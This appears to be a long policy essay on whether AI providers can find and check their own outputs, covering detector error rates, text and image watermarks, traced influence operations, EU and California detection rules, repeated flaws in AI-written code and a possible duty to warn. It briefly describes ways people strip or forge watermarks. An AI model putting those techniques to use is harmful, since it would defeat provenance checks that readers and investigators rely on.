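Suppose a provider tests a million web pages with a detector that catches 90% of the provider's own outputs and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 5% of the pages are the provider's outputs, the detector flags 45,000 of those 50,000 pages. It also flags 9,500 of the other 950,000. A flag is therefore correct in 45,000 of 54,500 cases, or about 83% of the time.

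Now suppose that only 0.1% of the pages are the provider's. The detector flags 900 of those 1,000 pages and 9,990 of the rest, so a flag is right only about 8% of the time. The detector is exactly as good as before, but it has far more chances to make a false match than to find a real one. In general, if a share p of the pages is the provider's, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

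share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Either value of p could be realistic. Visokay and colleagues estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages they studied contained text that AI had written or edited. If one provider's models accounted for a fifth of those pages, p would be about 5%. For a small provider, or a large one looking for the outputs of a single old model, p might be near 0.1%, and it would be lower still for a provider looking for one flawed function.

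A provider can improve its odds of finding its outputs by choosing where to look. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most central sites. Some collections have much higher rates. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) puts the share at 89% for papers in PubMed Central, a large free archive, at the end of 2025. These figures cover all AI models, so the share for any one provider can be no higher.

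Cutting false positives helps more than catching a few more real outputs. If p is 0.1% and a detector catches every output but has a 1% false-positive rate, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it catches only 90% of outputs but has a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 47% would be correct. Gowal and colleagues reported that, after common edits such as cropping and compression, the version of their image watermark that Google offers to partners was detected 99.98% of the time at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Even with those figures, half the flags would be wrong if one image in a thousand carried the mark.

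The green-list test can do better because its false-positive rate is, in theory, very low. At the rates given earlier for 200-token passages of prose, about 97% of flags would be right even if only 0.1% of the passages were the provider's. But the test would flag fewer than one in a thousand of the provider's code files of the same length if only one token in five were a free choice. If a million such files included 1,000 of the provider's own, the provider could expect to find at most one of them, along with about 30 false matches.

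False matches also become more common as a provider changes its watermark. Gowal and colleagues point out that marked images stay in circulation, so the provider has to keep testing for old versions of the mark. If it tested each item for ten versions, each with an independent 0.1% false-positive rate, the overall rate would be about 1%.

A second test can remove most of the false flags. Suppose the provider retested the 10,890 pages flagged in the second example with an equally good detector whose mistakes were independent of the first one's. The second detector would still flag 810 of the provider's own pages and about 100 others, so a flag would be right 89% of the time. The improvement would be smaller if the two detectors tended to make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues did not count one commercial detector as a separate reading because its errors followed those of a detector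 they already used. For images, Gowal and colleagues suggest combining a watermark with a match to a stored fingerprint, since the two methods tend to fail in different ways.

Counting outputs is easier than finding them. If a provider knows its detector's error rates, it can subtract the expected false positives from the number of flags, even though it cannot tell which flags are false. Visokay and colleagues estimated false-positive rates partly from pages saved before 2022, when there was little AI text to find. But when outputs are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the count. In the second example, the detector flags 1.089% of all pages. If the false-positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would mean that the provider had about twice as many pages on the web as it thought.

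Checking a single item differs from a mass scan when there is already reason to suspect that item. Suppose a newspaper sends the provider an article, and other evidence suggests an even chance that the provider's model wrote it. With the original detector, a positive result raises the probability to about 99%, and a negative one lowers it to about 9%. The provider could therefore reasonably rely on the test of this article, while treating a positive result from a mass scan only as a reason to look further.

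### Following two influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows how a provider can trace where its outputs end up without a mass scan. It describes two covert propaganda campaigns, one linked to Russia and the other to Iran, whose operators used ChatGPT.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that they asked ChatGPT to assess draft articles against a publication's submission guidelines, suggest changes and write the email to the editor. OpenAI could see this work in its own records of the accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that the operators wrote most of their prompts in Persian and also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports.

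ChatGPT's records could show what the operators had asked for, but the investigators had to look at public pages for evidence of the articles' publication and reach. They identified almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the operators' social media comments had drawn few likes or replies.

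CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's count of articles published under the operation's bylines. This suggests that the investigators learned the invented names from the accounts and then searched for them. OpenAI's EU text watermark is unlikely to have helped much, because it was announced only in October. A search by name could include articles that ChatGPT had barely changed, and would miss any the operators placed under a name OpenAI did not know.

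Other people could make the same search once they had the names. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites NBC News's count of at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor by four of the invented authors. The *Washington Post* traced how another article reached a weekly newspaper in Florida. As Mina recounts, the publisher had received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years and did not know the author was invented.

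Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Meta could see activity on its social networks and OpenAI could see the drafting, so each had evidence the other lacked.

In the Russian case, the records led OpenAI to material that ChatGPT had mostly not written. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Because some of these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. Its local staff appear not to have known this, and they produced most of its published work themselves, so a scan for ChatGPT's outputs would have missed that work.

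The reports were also unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", since they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and NPR found a Peruvian report that one such event had taken place. This coverage supports the claim that an event took place, but the evidence that Russians arranged it came mainly from the operators' own reports.

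OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) shows a more direct match. It reproduces posts on X with text and images that a group, probably based in China, had made with ChatGPT. Investigators can also find material that their company's models did not make. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a follow-up on the Russian campaign that Meta's report had helped to expose, says that the operators had used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

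By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. These cases show that a provider can trace a particular group's work when investigators have suspicious accounts or a tip to start from, but not that it could list the places where its ordinary customers' outputs have gone. Outsiders can check the published articles and posts, but must trust OpenAI about what was in the accounts.

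### What stays out of reach

A crawler can find the copy of the login check in the booking site's public repository, but not the copy running on the site. When a crawler visits the login page, the server sends it the page that a browser displays, but not the code that checks the password. The provider could test the site for the flaw by submitting an empty code, but it would then be trying to break into a customer's account. If the repository were private, the crawler would find neither copy.

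Internal documents are just as hard to find. A company may use a model to write contracts, board papers or staff instructions and never publish them. The provider might see one again if an employee uploaded it to the provider's chatbot for a summary, but otherwise the provider would have to ask the company.

A crawler cannot find private messages either, although a provider may know that a customer intended to send them. Mina describes a case from Anthropic's September investigation in which an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who did not know AI was involved. Anthropic could examine how the operator had used Claude, but even a perfect watermark would not have let Anthropic search other people's chats for copies.

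A provider can miss rewritten text on a public page, because the detector may not flag the page even if a crawler has saved it. A programmer can also rename the variables and reorganise a function until nothing matches the original, but the new version may keep the original's flaws. For example, it may still accept an empty verification code for an account that has no code pending.

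## Who else can check an output

The security researcher who found the flawed login check could see the flaw but had no way to test whether a particular model had written the code. Whether outsiders can run such a test depends on how the provider built its detector and who the provider lets use it.

### Three ways to build a detector

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to keep the watermark key and run every test itself. Outsiders then learn only what it chooses to tell them. Bray (2026) points out in *Text Watermarking* that a provider needs to keep only the seed for the random choices secret. The method can be public. For example, anyone can run Google's open-source SynthID-Text, but without Google's key they won't detect the watermark in Gemini's text.

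A provider can also keep the key, run the test on its own machines, and return a result for each text that other people send in. With a hosted service, the provider still decides who may ask, how often, what score counts as a match and how much of the score to reveal. Bray expects that some people will be refused an answer because they are not entitled to one or have not paid enough. The provider also receives every submitted text, which may deter a newspaper from checking a leaked document.

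A publicly verifiable mark needs no such service. Like Content Credentials, it uses a private key to make marks and a public key that can only check them. Cryptographers have found a way to put a digital signature into the wording of a text. The model writes a short opening as usual, and the software signs a hash of it, which gives a string of ones and zeros. The model then writes the rest in short blocks, each of which carries one digit of the signature. To place a 1, the model drafts a block, the software hashes it to a single digit, and the model tries again if the result is 0. This takes two drafts per block on average. Anyone can later hash the blocks to recover the digits and use the public key to check whether they form a valid signature for the opening.

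The drawback is that the signature needs a long text. At 16 characters per block, a 300-digit signature would take up about 4,800 characters, or some 800 words. Some blocks have only one plausible wording, so the scheme includes spare digits that let the checker repair a few wrong digits. A thorough edit would still break the signature. A secret-key test can work on a couple of hundred tokens because it adds up weak evidence from whatever text is left.

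If the provider publishes the checking key, others can run the test themselves, so the provider can no longer refuse a test or misreport its result. It also could not easily disown a text with a valid signature. It would still choose which outputs to mark, and only its logs could connect them with an account. It could also sign a text that its model never wrote, so a valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key marked the text.

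A reader suggested a simpler scheme in the comments on *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a blog post by Aaronson, the computer scientist who designed an early text watermark at OpenAI. Anthropic would hash every passage Claude writes and let anyone check whether a given hash is on the list. Another reader raised the same weakness, asking what would stop Anthropic from adding the hash of any text it liked.

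### The argument for restricting access

Providers are more willing to give the public access to their image detectors than to their text detectors. The case for restricting access to text detectors is that open access helps people remove or forge marks, that results for text are unreliable, and that false accusations harm people.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for not releasing a text watermark. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* quotes a spokesperson who mentioned circumvention by bad actors and a possible disproportionate impact on people who don't speak English. Aaronson, however, recalls that OpenAI's leadership worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one. A provider might restrict a detector for the same commercial reason, since some customers don't want others to find out that they used AI.

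Restricting access to a detector gives only modest protection against people removing a watermark, because they can remove it without one. Aaronson lists several ways, such as translating the text between English and French, or asking the model to put emojis between the words and then deleting them. A detector would save them some effort, because they could change a few words at a time, test the text again and stop once the watermark was gone.

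Forgery is a better reason for caution. Suppose someone wants to circulate a version of a politician's letter that tests as machine-written. With unlimited access to a detector that returns scores, they could try several wordings of each sentence and keep whichever scored highest. If the provider had published the secret key of a green-list watermark, the forger would not need to experiment. In the earlier 200-token example, about 30 extra green tokens would be enough to make the text test as machine-written.

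A provider can make this kind of forgery much harder without excluding anyone, by limiting the number of requests and reporting only whether a text passes. A signature that the public can check but not make would prevent it altogether. But the forger could more easily ask the model to rewrite the letter. The new version would carry a genuine watermark, and restricting the detector would not prevent this.

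**Unreliable results.** The figures for OpenAI's text watermark support this premise. Rijo reported that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, and 17% after someone has changed a quarter of the words. Suppose a teacher tests 100 short essays, 20 of which came from ChatGPT with its watermark on. The detector would flag about 16 of those 20 if the students changed nothing, and three or four if they each changed a quarter of the words. In both cases, it would also flag about one honest essay.

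In the second case, roughly one flag in five is wrong. If an essay passes the test, the chance that it came from ChatGPT falls only from 20% to about 17%. The test should work better on longer essays, but a teacher who treated a pass as proof of honest work would often be wrong.

Teachers can still check essays if a provider closes its watermark detector. When colleagues ask Aaronson for help, he mostly sends them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for habits of style. He admires Google's decision to watermark Gemini's text but thinks it was of limited use to academics because Google let so few people test for the mark. A provider could also open its detector and have it give no verdict on short passages, or print the error rates beside each result. It cannot make anyone read those rates, though, and a wrong result from the model's own maker might do more damage than one from another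 company.

**False accusations.** Even a detector that made no errors could lead to false accusations, because it tests for a model's wording, not for cheating. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the text she hands in will be watermarked throughout, even if her course allows translation. A more accurate detector would flag her more reliably, so waiting for better methods before opening access deals with the second premise but does little about false accusations.

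Restricting access also does not stop people who can punish a writer from seeing the results. The EU's code of practice lists educational organisations and the police as expert users, but not students or suspects. A student whose university had access could not repeat the test, run it on her earlier drafts or show that it also flags other people's work. If everyone could use the detector, there would probably be more accusations, but the accused would be better able to answer them.

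A restricted detector also leaves the provider to judge its own outputs. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that only the provider with the key can run its test, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. In the login case, the provider would have an obvious reason to hope the file was not its own. If it reported finding no watermark, the booking site would have to trust that report.

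Giving vetted researchers access to the detector helps with part of this problem. They can submit texts they know the model wrote and texts they know people wrote, then count the mistakes, which would expose a poor detector. But to check whether the provider answered honestly about the booking site's file, they would need to be able to submit that file too.

The three premises are reasonable grounds for limiting how many tests a person can run and wording the results cautiously, but weaker grounds for limiting who can run a test. People can remove marks without a detector, and the institutions most likely to accuse someone can get access anyway.

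### The EU's code of practice

The marking requirement in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act does not specify who must be able to detect the marks. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in June 2026, is much more detailed.

The Code is voluntary, but Article 50(2) is binding. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that has not signed must show that its own measures are adequate. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, such a provider may have to compare its measures with the Code's and may get more requests for information from the authorities.

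The verb in each measure determines how strongly the measure binds a signatory. "Will" marks a requirement, "encouraged" marks an optional step that the Code recommends, and "may" marks either an optional step without a recommendation or a free choice of method. For example, a signatory *will* offer a detector, is *encouraged* to help make it available inside social networks and messaging services, and *may* keep a log of outputs to help recognise them.

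**Marking.** Images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer that someone pastes into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. This requirement starts at the 200-token minimum mentioned earlier, although the Code acknowledges that a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text.

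**Logging.** The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (May 2026) treated logging as one of five approaches, alongside watermarking. The Code makes it an optional supplement that does not satisfy the law on its own. A signatory that logs or fingerprints outputs for this purpose must record only the output data, give users control over what it stores and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Such a record could help the provider recognise the login check, but it would not show which account had asked for it. The Code adds that this measure does not commit signatories to keeping prompts in general.

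**Access to detectors.** A signatory can comply by publishing a specification that lets anyone build a detector, by releasing detection software, or by running a hosted service. It can therefore keep its watermark key secret. If the general public may come across the outputs, they must be able to use the detector for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access with no limit on volume.

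Text watermarks are the main exception. Because they are less reliable, a signatory may restrict this part of its detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, who come from roughly the same groups. The restriction is supposed to last only until more reliable methods become the state of the art. But the Code sets no date or error rate at which the restriction must end, so a provider could argue for a long time that the methods were not yet good enough.

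**Submitted content.** A signatory may use what people submit only to look for marks, and must delete it immediately afterwards. Narrow exceptions cover security, preventing abuse, keeping the detector working and improvements that users have agreed to, but the signatory may not keep a word-for-word copy. A signatory that followed the rule could not collect its outputs from the files that people check, which is one of the sources described in the previous section.

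Users can also download a signed result containing a hash of the content, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. The provider could not later deny giving that result, although the signature would not show that the result was correct.

**Retired detectors.** A signatory to the Code can replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still recognises older marks. If it withdraws a detector without replacing it, for instance because it is closing down, it must give the detector to the authorities that supervise the AI market, under confidentiality safeguards. The authorities could then still recognise the company's old outputs, but the public could not. An authority that can keep a defunct company's detector could presumably also keep a copy of one still in use and run tests when somebody disputes a provider's answer. The Code does not require this, but signatories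 must give authorities access to their detectors on a reasoned request.

**Working with other detectors.** Someone who does not know which model wrote a text may have to try one provider's detector after another, and each extra test adds a chance of a false match. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer a way to avoid this repeated testing. They can agree on a standard way to pass a query to the right detector, put a readable signpost in each output that identifies the detector to use, run a shared detector, or use another solution that works about as well.

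The Code also sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their detectors against internal ones. They may bring in independent experts, and they must show the authorities their compliance documents if the authorities make a reasoned request. The public may therefore still depend on what a provider chooses to publish to learn how often its detector is wrong.

OpenAI endorsed the Code the day after its publication but asked, in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), for it to remain flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. The exception for text gives providers much of that flexibility.

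### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires some companies to offer a free public tool for detecting images, video and audio, but not text, that their AI systems made or altered. The law applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Anyone must be able to check a file by uploading it or giving its web address, though companies may set reasonable limits to protect the security of their systems. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, moved the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50(2) began to apply.

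The law divides what a detection tool might find into two kinds of information. System provenance data concerns the type of device, system or service that made the content, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data contains either personal information or details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The tool must report any system provenance data it finds and withhold any personal provenance data. If a picture's metadata names both the image generator and the photographer who used it, the tool would show the generator's name but not the photographer's.

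The company must also place a hidden disclosure in each item, giving the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company may be able to look up that identifier in its own records, even though its public tool may not reveal who the user was. The law thus lets the public recognise an output, but the provider keeps its advantage in identifying the user who generated it.

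As in the EU, companies face limits on what they can do with submitted files. They may not keep a file longer than they need to comply with the law, or keep any personal provenance data found in it. A violation can cost a company $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 2027, AB 853 requires large online platforms to check what people post for standard provenance data and let users see the system provenance data. Its duties for makers of cameras and recorders begin in 2028.

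Aaronson had hoped that California would require watermarks for text as well. He saw watermarking as a collective-action problem, since the only company to mark its text might lose customers to competitors. EU law eventually required all of the companies to mark their text.

### Practice in December 2026

The main providers now let almost anyone check pictures and restrict who can check text.

| Provider | Files that anyone can check | Who can check text |
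|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Files with Claude's Content Credentials | Eligible organisations and selected business customers, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Supported images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Images, video and audio | A heavily restricted group, by Aaronson's account in August |

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to test for it. The company said then that it would soon offer a detection service and was still working out the details. Anthropic still limits the service to a private preview, which also includes some businesses that must check the marks on their own Claude outputs to meet legal obligations. Others can register interest, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time but has given no date.

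Since July, OpenAI has let other companies build its image and audio checks into their own software. It extended this work to text in October but did not release a public text checker. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and says researchers get access first.

OpenAI's text watermark detector can find only text that carries the watermark. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the company applies this watermark, called textGrain, to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. An essay that a student in Texas wrote with ChatGPT would normally have no mark, so an approved researcher would get a negative result even with a perfect detector. Claude's watermark applies worldwide, so a negative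 result from Anthropic's detector is somewhat more informative, at least for long, unedited text from a recent model.

Providers of older systems had four extra months to start marking their outputs, and that period ended on 2 December. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies the regulation that gave them the extra time as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used last summer counted as older systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that their providers must now mark outputs too, or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

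Outputs that people had generated and made available before 2 August stay exempt, so much unmarked text and many unmarked images will remain in circulation. The deadline also did not end the restriction on text detectors. On the day of the deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text had come from their tools. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

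Ball's objection is broader and also applies to images. Even if a provider fully follows the marking rule, a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat will learn nothing from the mark. A public checker helps only if that person already suspects the picture and knows which company's checker to try. The signposts and shared detectors due in February could help them choose a checker, but they would still have to think of checking.

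## Faulty outputs already in use and the duty to warn

A detector can show that a model wrote something, but not whether the output is safe to use. The booking site's login page is insecure whoever wrote it, and several hundred other customers may have received the same function. The argument for a duty to warn depends on whether models repeat their mistakes, because a provider that learned of an isolated mistake would have nobody else to warn.

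### Repeated mistakes

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs. They scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep, which search for known insecure patterns. For each model, they then built a table linking features that a visitor can see, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws the model tends to write in the code behind them. The table for Claude 4.5 Opus, for instance, links password logins to insecure random numbers.

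The researchers used these tables to predict the flaws in new web applications that the same models generated. In 69.4% of the applications, at least one prediction matched a flaw that CodeQL found, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%.

A scanner's finding does not prove that anyone could break in. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. The models scored between 12% and 36% on the researchers' measure of how far flaws persist when a request is reworded. A provider can therefore expect a flaw to recur, but cannot assume that everyone who asked for a login page received it.

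Different companies' models can also make the same mistake. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models on identical requests for small automation programs. The same kinds of flaw appeared in the same kinds of program, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. A provider that warned only its own customers would not reach people who got the same flaw from a rival's model.

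Some outputs are dangerous only because a model repeats them. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave the same 16-character password 18 times. Irregular estimated that an attacker who knew which passwords the model tends to produce would face about 27 bits of uncertainty, or some 130 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. A truly random password of that length would have about 98 bits. Coding agents sometimes put such passwords into configuration files without being asked, and Irregular found dozens of results on the code-hosting site GitHub by searching for fragments typical of these passwords.

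Models also invent the names of packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install from public registries. An attacker can register an invented name, publish code under it, and wait for someone to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names appeared in the answers of all five models.

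There is evidence of repetition in real projects too. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for AI-written code in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. However, people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. Both findings depend on how well the classifier told AI code from human code.

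### The Vibe Security Radar

Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, a project that counts AI-written flaws that reach released software. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI tool write a program without reading the result closely. The researchers start with a public security advisory and find the commit, or saved change, that fixed the flaw. They then trace the code's history back to the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, they flag it. AI agents then examine the repository to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

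By March 2026 this method had identified 74 confirmed cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported six for January, 15 for February and 35 for March. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the project had found about 18 over seven months of 2025, and 14 of the 74 were critical and 25 high-risk. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, later listed 78 cases, with coverage up to 24 March.

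The increase does not show that AI-written code became less secure, because people were also using much more of it. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in the previous month. Comparing AI with human programmers would require the number of flaws per line of code, which the Radar does not measure. At the end of October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described progress as slow.

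Zhao thinks the true number of cases is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 in open-source software. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 300 security advisories and relied heavily on vibe coding, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because its authors had removed most of the signatures. The dashboard shows a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned, and the method presumably cannot trace the rest because it starts from a fix. A flaw in a private program such as the booking site's would probably never get an advisory.

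Signatures can also mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that programmers can lose them by merging several commits into one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that anyone can write any co-author tag, so a signature can also appear on code that the named co-author didn't write.

Tools that sign their work therefore look worse than tools that don't. Claude Code appears most often among the Radar's cases, which Zhao says is mostly because it always leaves a signature. Inline suggestions from GitHub's Copilot leave no trace. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, and signatures survive on 90 of the first tool's and 10 of the second's. The first tool would look nine times as dangerous in the Radar's counts. A provider could improve its apparent record by dropping signatures, but that would make the flaws harder for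 outsiders to trace.

### What the provider's log would show

A provider that keeps logs can search them for the faulty code, so it does not need signatures. Suppose its model wrote the flawed login check for 600 accounts, spread evenly over six months, and 240 of those customers put it into live use. The provider knows neither number when the researcher's message arrives. Its log goes back 30 days, so a search that allows for small differences in the code finds about 100 accounts, of which about 40 have a live copy.

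For each account, the log records who received the function, when, what they had asked for and exactly what the model wrote, but not whether they shipped it. A provider that treated all 100 accounts as vulnerable sites would therefore be wrong about 60 of them.

If the provider writes to all 100, and half of those with a live copy fix it, that removes 20 of the 240 live copies, or about 8%. Waiting would reduce the number it can warn, because each day it deletes the records of about three more affected accounts. It would therefore need to save the matching records first, if its contracts allow this.

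The provider will probably still have its customer list after deleting the outputs. If 200,000 customers used the coding model during those six months, it could write to all of them. The warning would reach nearly every account that received the function, but only about one recipient in 830 would have a live copy, so most would have no reason to read the next warning carefully.

### The argument for a duty to warn

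The argument has four premises: the provider knows about the flaw, it can identify the customers who may be affected, it can reach them, and the harm a warning would prevent outweighs the burden of giving it. If all four are true, a provider that keeps quiet leaves people exposed to a danger it could reduce with little effort.

The provider can learn of the flaw from the researcher's message and a quick test, but it needs its log to find out that the flaw is repeated and who else received it. The researcher has seen one faulty page, while the provider can see from its log that its model wrote the same function for 100 customers in a month, which none of those customers can see from their own copy.

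Identifying the customers is harder when a reseller such as AWS holds the logs. The model's maker might know about the flaw, but only the reseller could find out who received the faulty function, so they would have to cooperate to warn those customers. The maker could send the function to the reseller and ask it to search its logs and pass on the warning.

Whether the benefit of a warning exceeds its cost depends on the flaw. Suppose the search and the letters cost $20,000, and each of the 100 customers spends $200 on checking, bringing the total to $40,000. If each live copy has a 5% chance of being successfully attacked over the next year, with an average loss of $100,000, then fixing 20 copies prevents an expected loss of $100,000. If the chance is only 1%, the benefit falls to $20,000, which is less than the cost of the warning.

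Much of that loss would fall on hotel guests, who have no say in whether the booking site checks its code. A provider that considered only its customers' interests would therefore undervalue the warning.

### The American post-sale duty to warn

American product law contains a very similar argument. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability is a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It does not bind courts, but many draw on it. Under section 10, a seller can be liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have warned. All four of the following conditions must hold.

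| Condition in section 10 | The login case |
|---|---|
| The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to persons or property | The provider knows about the flaw, but a stolen booking may not be the right kind of harm |
| The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk | It can identify about 100 accounts from the log, and the others only as part of a much larger customer list |
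| The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the recipients can act on it | Customers can correct the function; hotel guests cannot |
| The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning | This depends on the likelihood and cost of an attack |

The duty therefore applies only if the seller can identify users. According to the Restatement's commentary, customer records may show whom to warn, and a seller without such records may have no duty at all. A provider could therefore benefit from deleting its logs early. But under the commentary, records that identify only a class of users can be enough, and a seller that cannot write to people directly can warn them through the public media. A provider with a customer list could still owe a general warning after its logs are gone.

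It is less clear that the login check is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, and extends the term to other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over defects in a chatbot app, but distinguished them from complaints about the app's ideas and expression. Code written by a model is text that a machine can run, so lawyers could argue either that it is a product or that it isn't.

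The case for a duty under section 10 also depends on the kind of harm. If a stranger reads a guest's bookings or charges a room to her card, the guest has probably lost privacy or money but suffered no physical injury or property damage. The case would be stronger if the same function restricted access to the controls of a hospital's drug pumps.

### Does generated code count as a product in the EU?

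The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties, including having a policy for coordinated disclosure, apply from 11 December 2027.

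These duties would probably not require the provider to report the login check. Under the Act, a manufacturer is a company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a customer sells an app that contains the function, the customer is the app's manufacturer. The provider may be the manufacturer of the coding tool, but the tool may be secure. An attacker who submits an empty code exploits a weakness in the customer's app.

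The Act might not cover the booking site. It covers a website or cloud service only in limited cases, for example when an app cannot work without it and the app's manufacturer is responsible for it. Even if the Act did cover the site, the owner would not have to report until there was reliable evidence of an attack, and the researcher's discovery of the flaw would not be enough.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including an AI system, as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer. But its introductory notes exclude information from the definition of a product and give "the mere source code of software" as an example. The coding tool is therefore a product, but the function it writes probably isn't when a customer receives it as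 text.

An injured person could still argue that the tool was defective because it kept producing insecure code, or that the function became a defective component once a customer built it into an app. Courts would have to decide whether to accept either argument. The claim would also have to involve damage the Directive covers, which is death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. A breach of privacy is not enough by itself.

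The Directive imposes no general duty to write to past customers, but it may affect what a provider does with its logs. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, and can presume the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A log showing that the provider's model repeated the flaw hundreds of times could help the claimant, particularly if the provider knew about the flaw and said nothing.

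### Coordinated disclosure without a common maintainer

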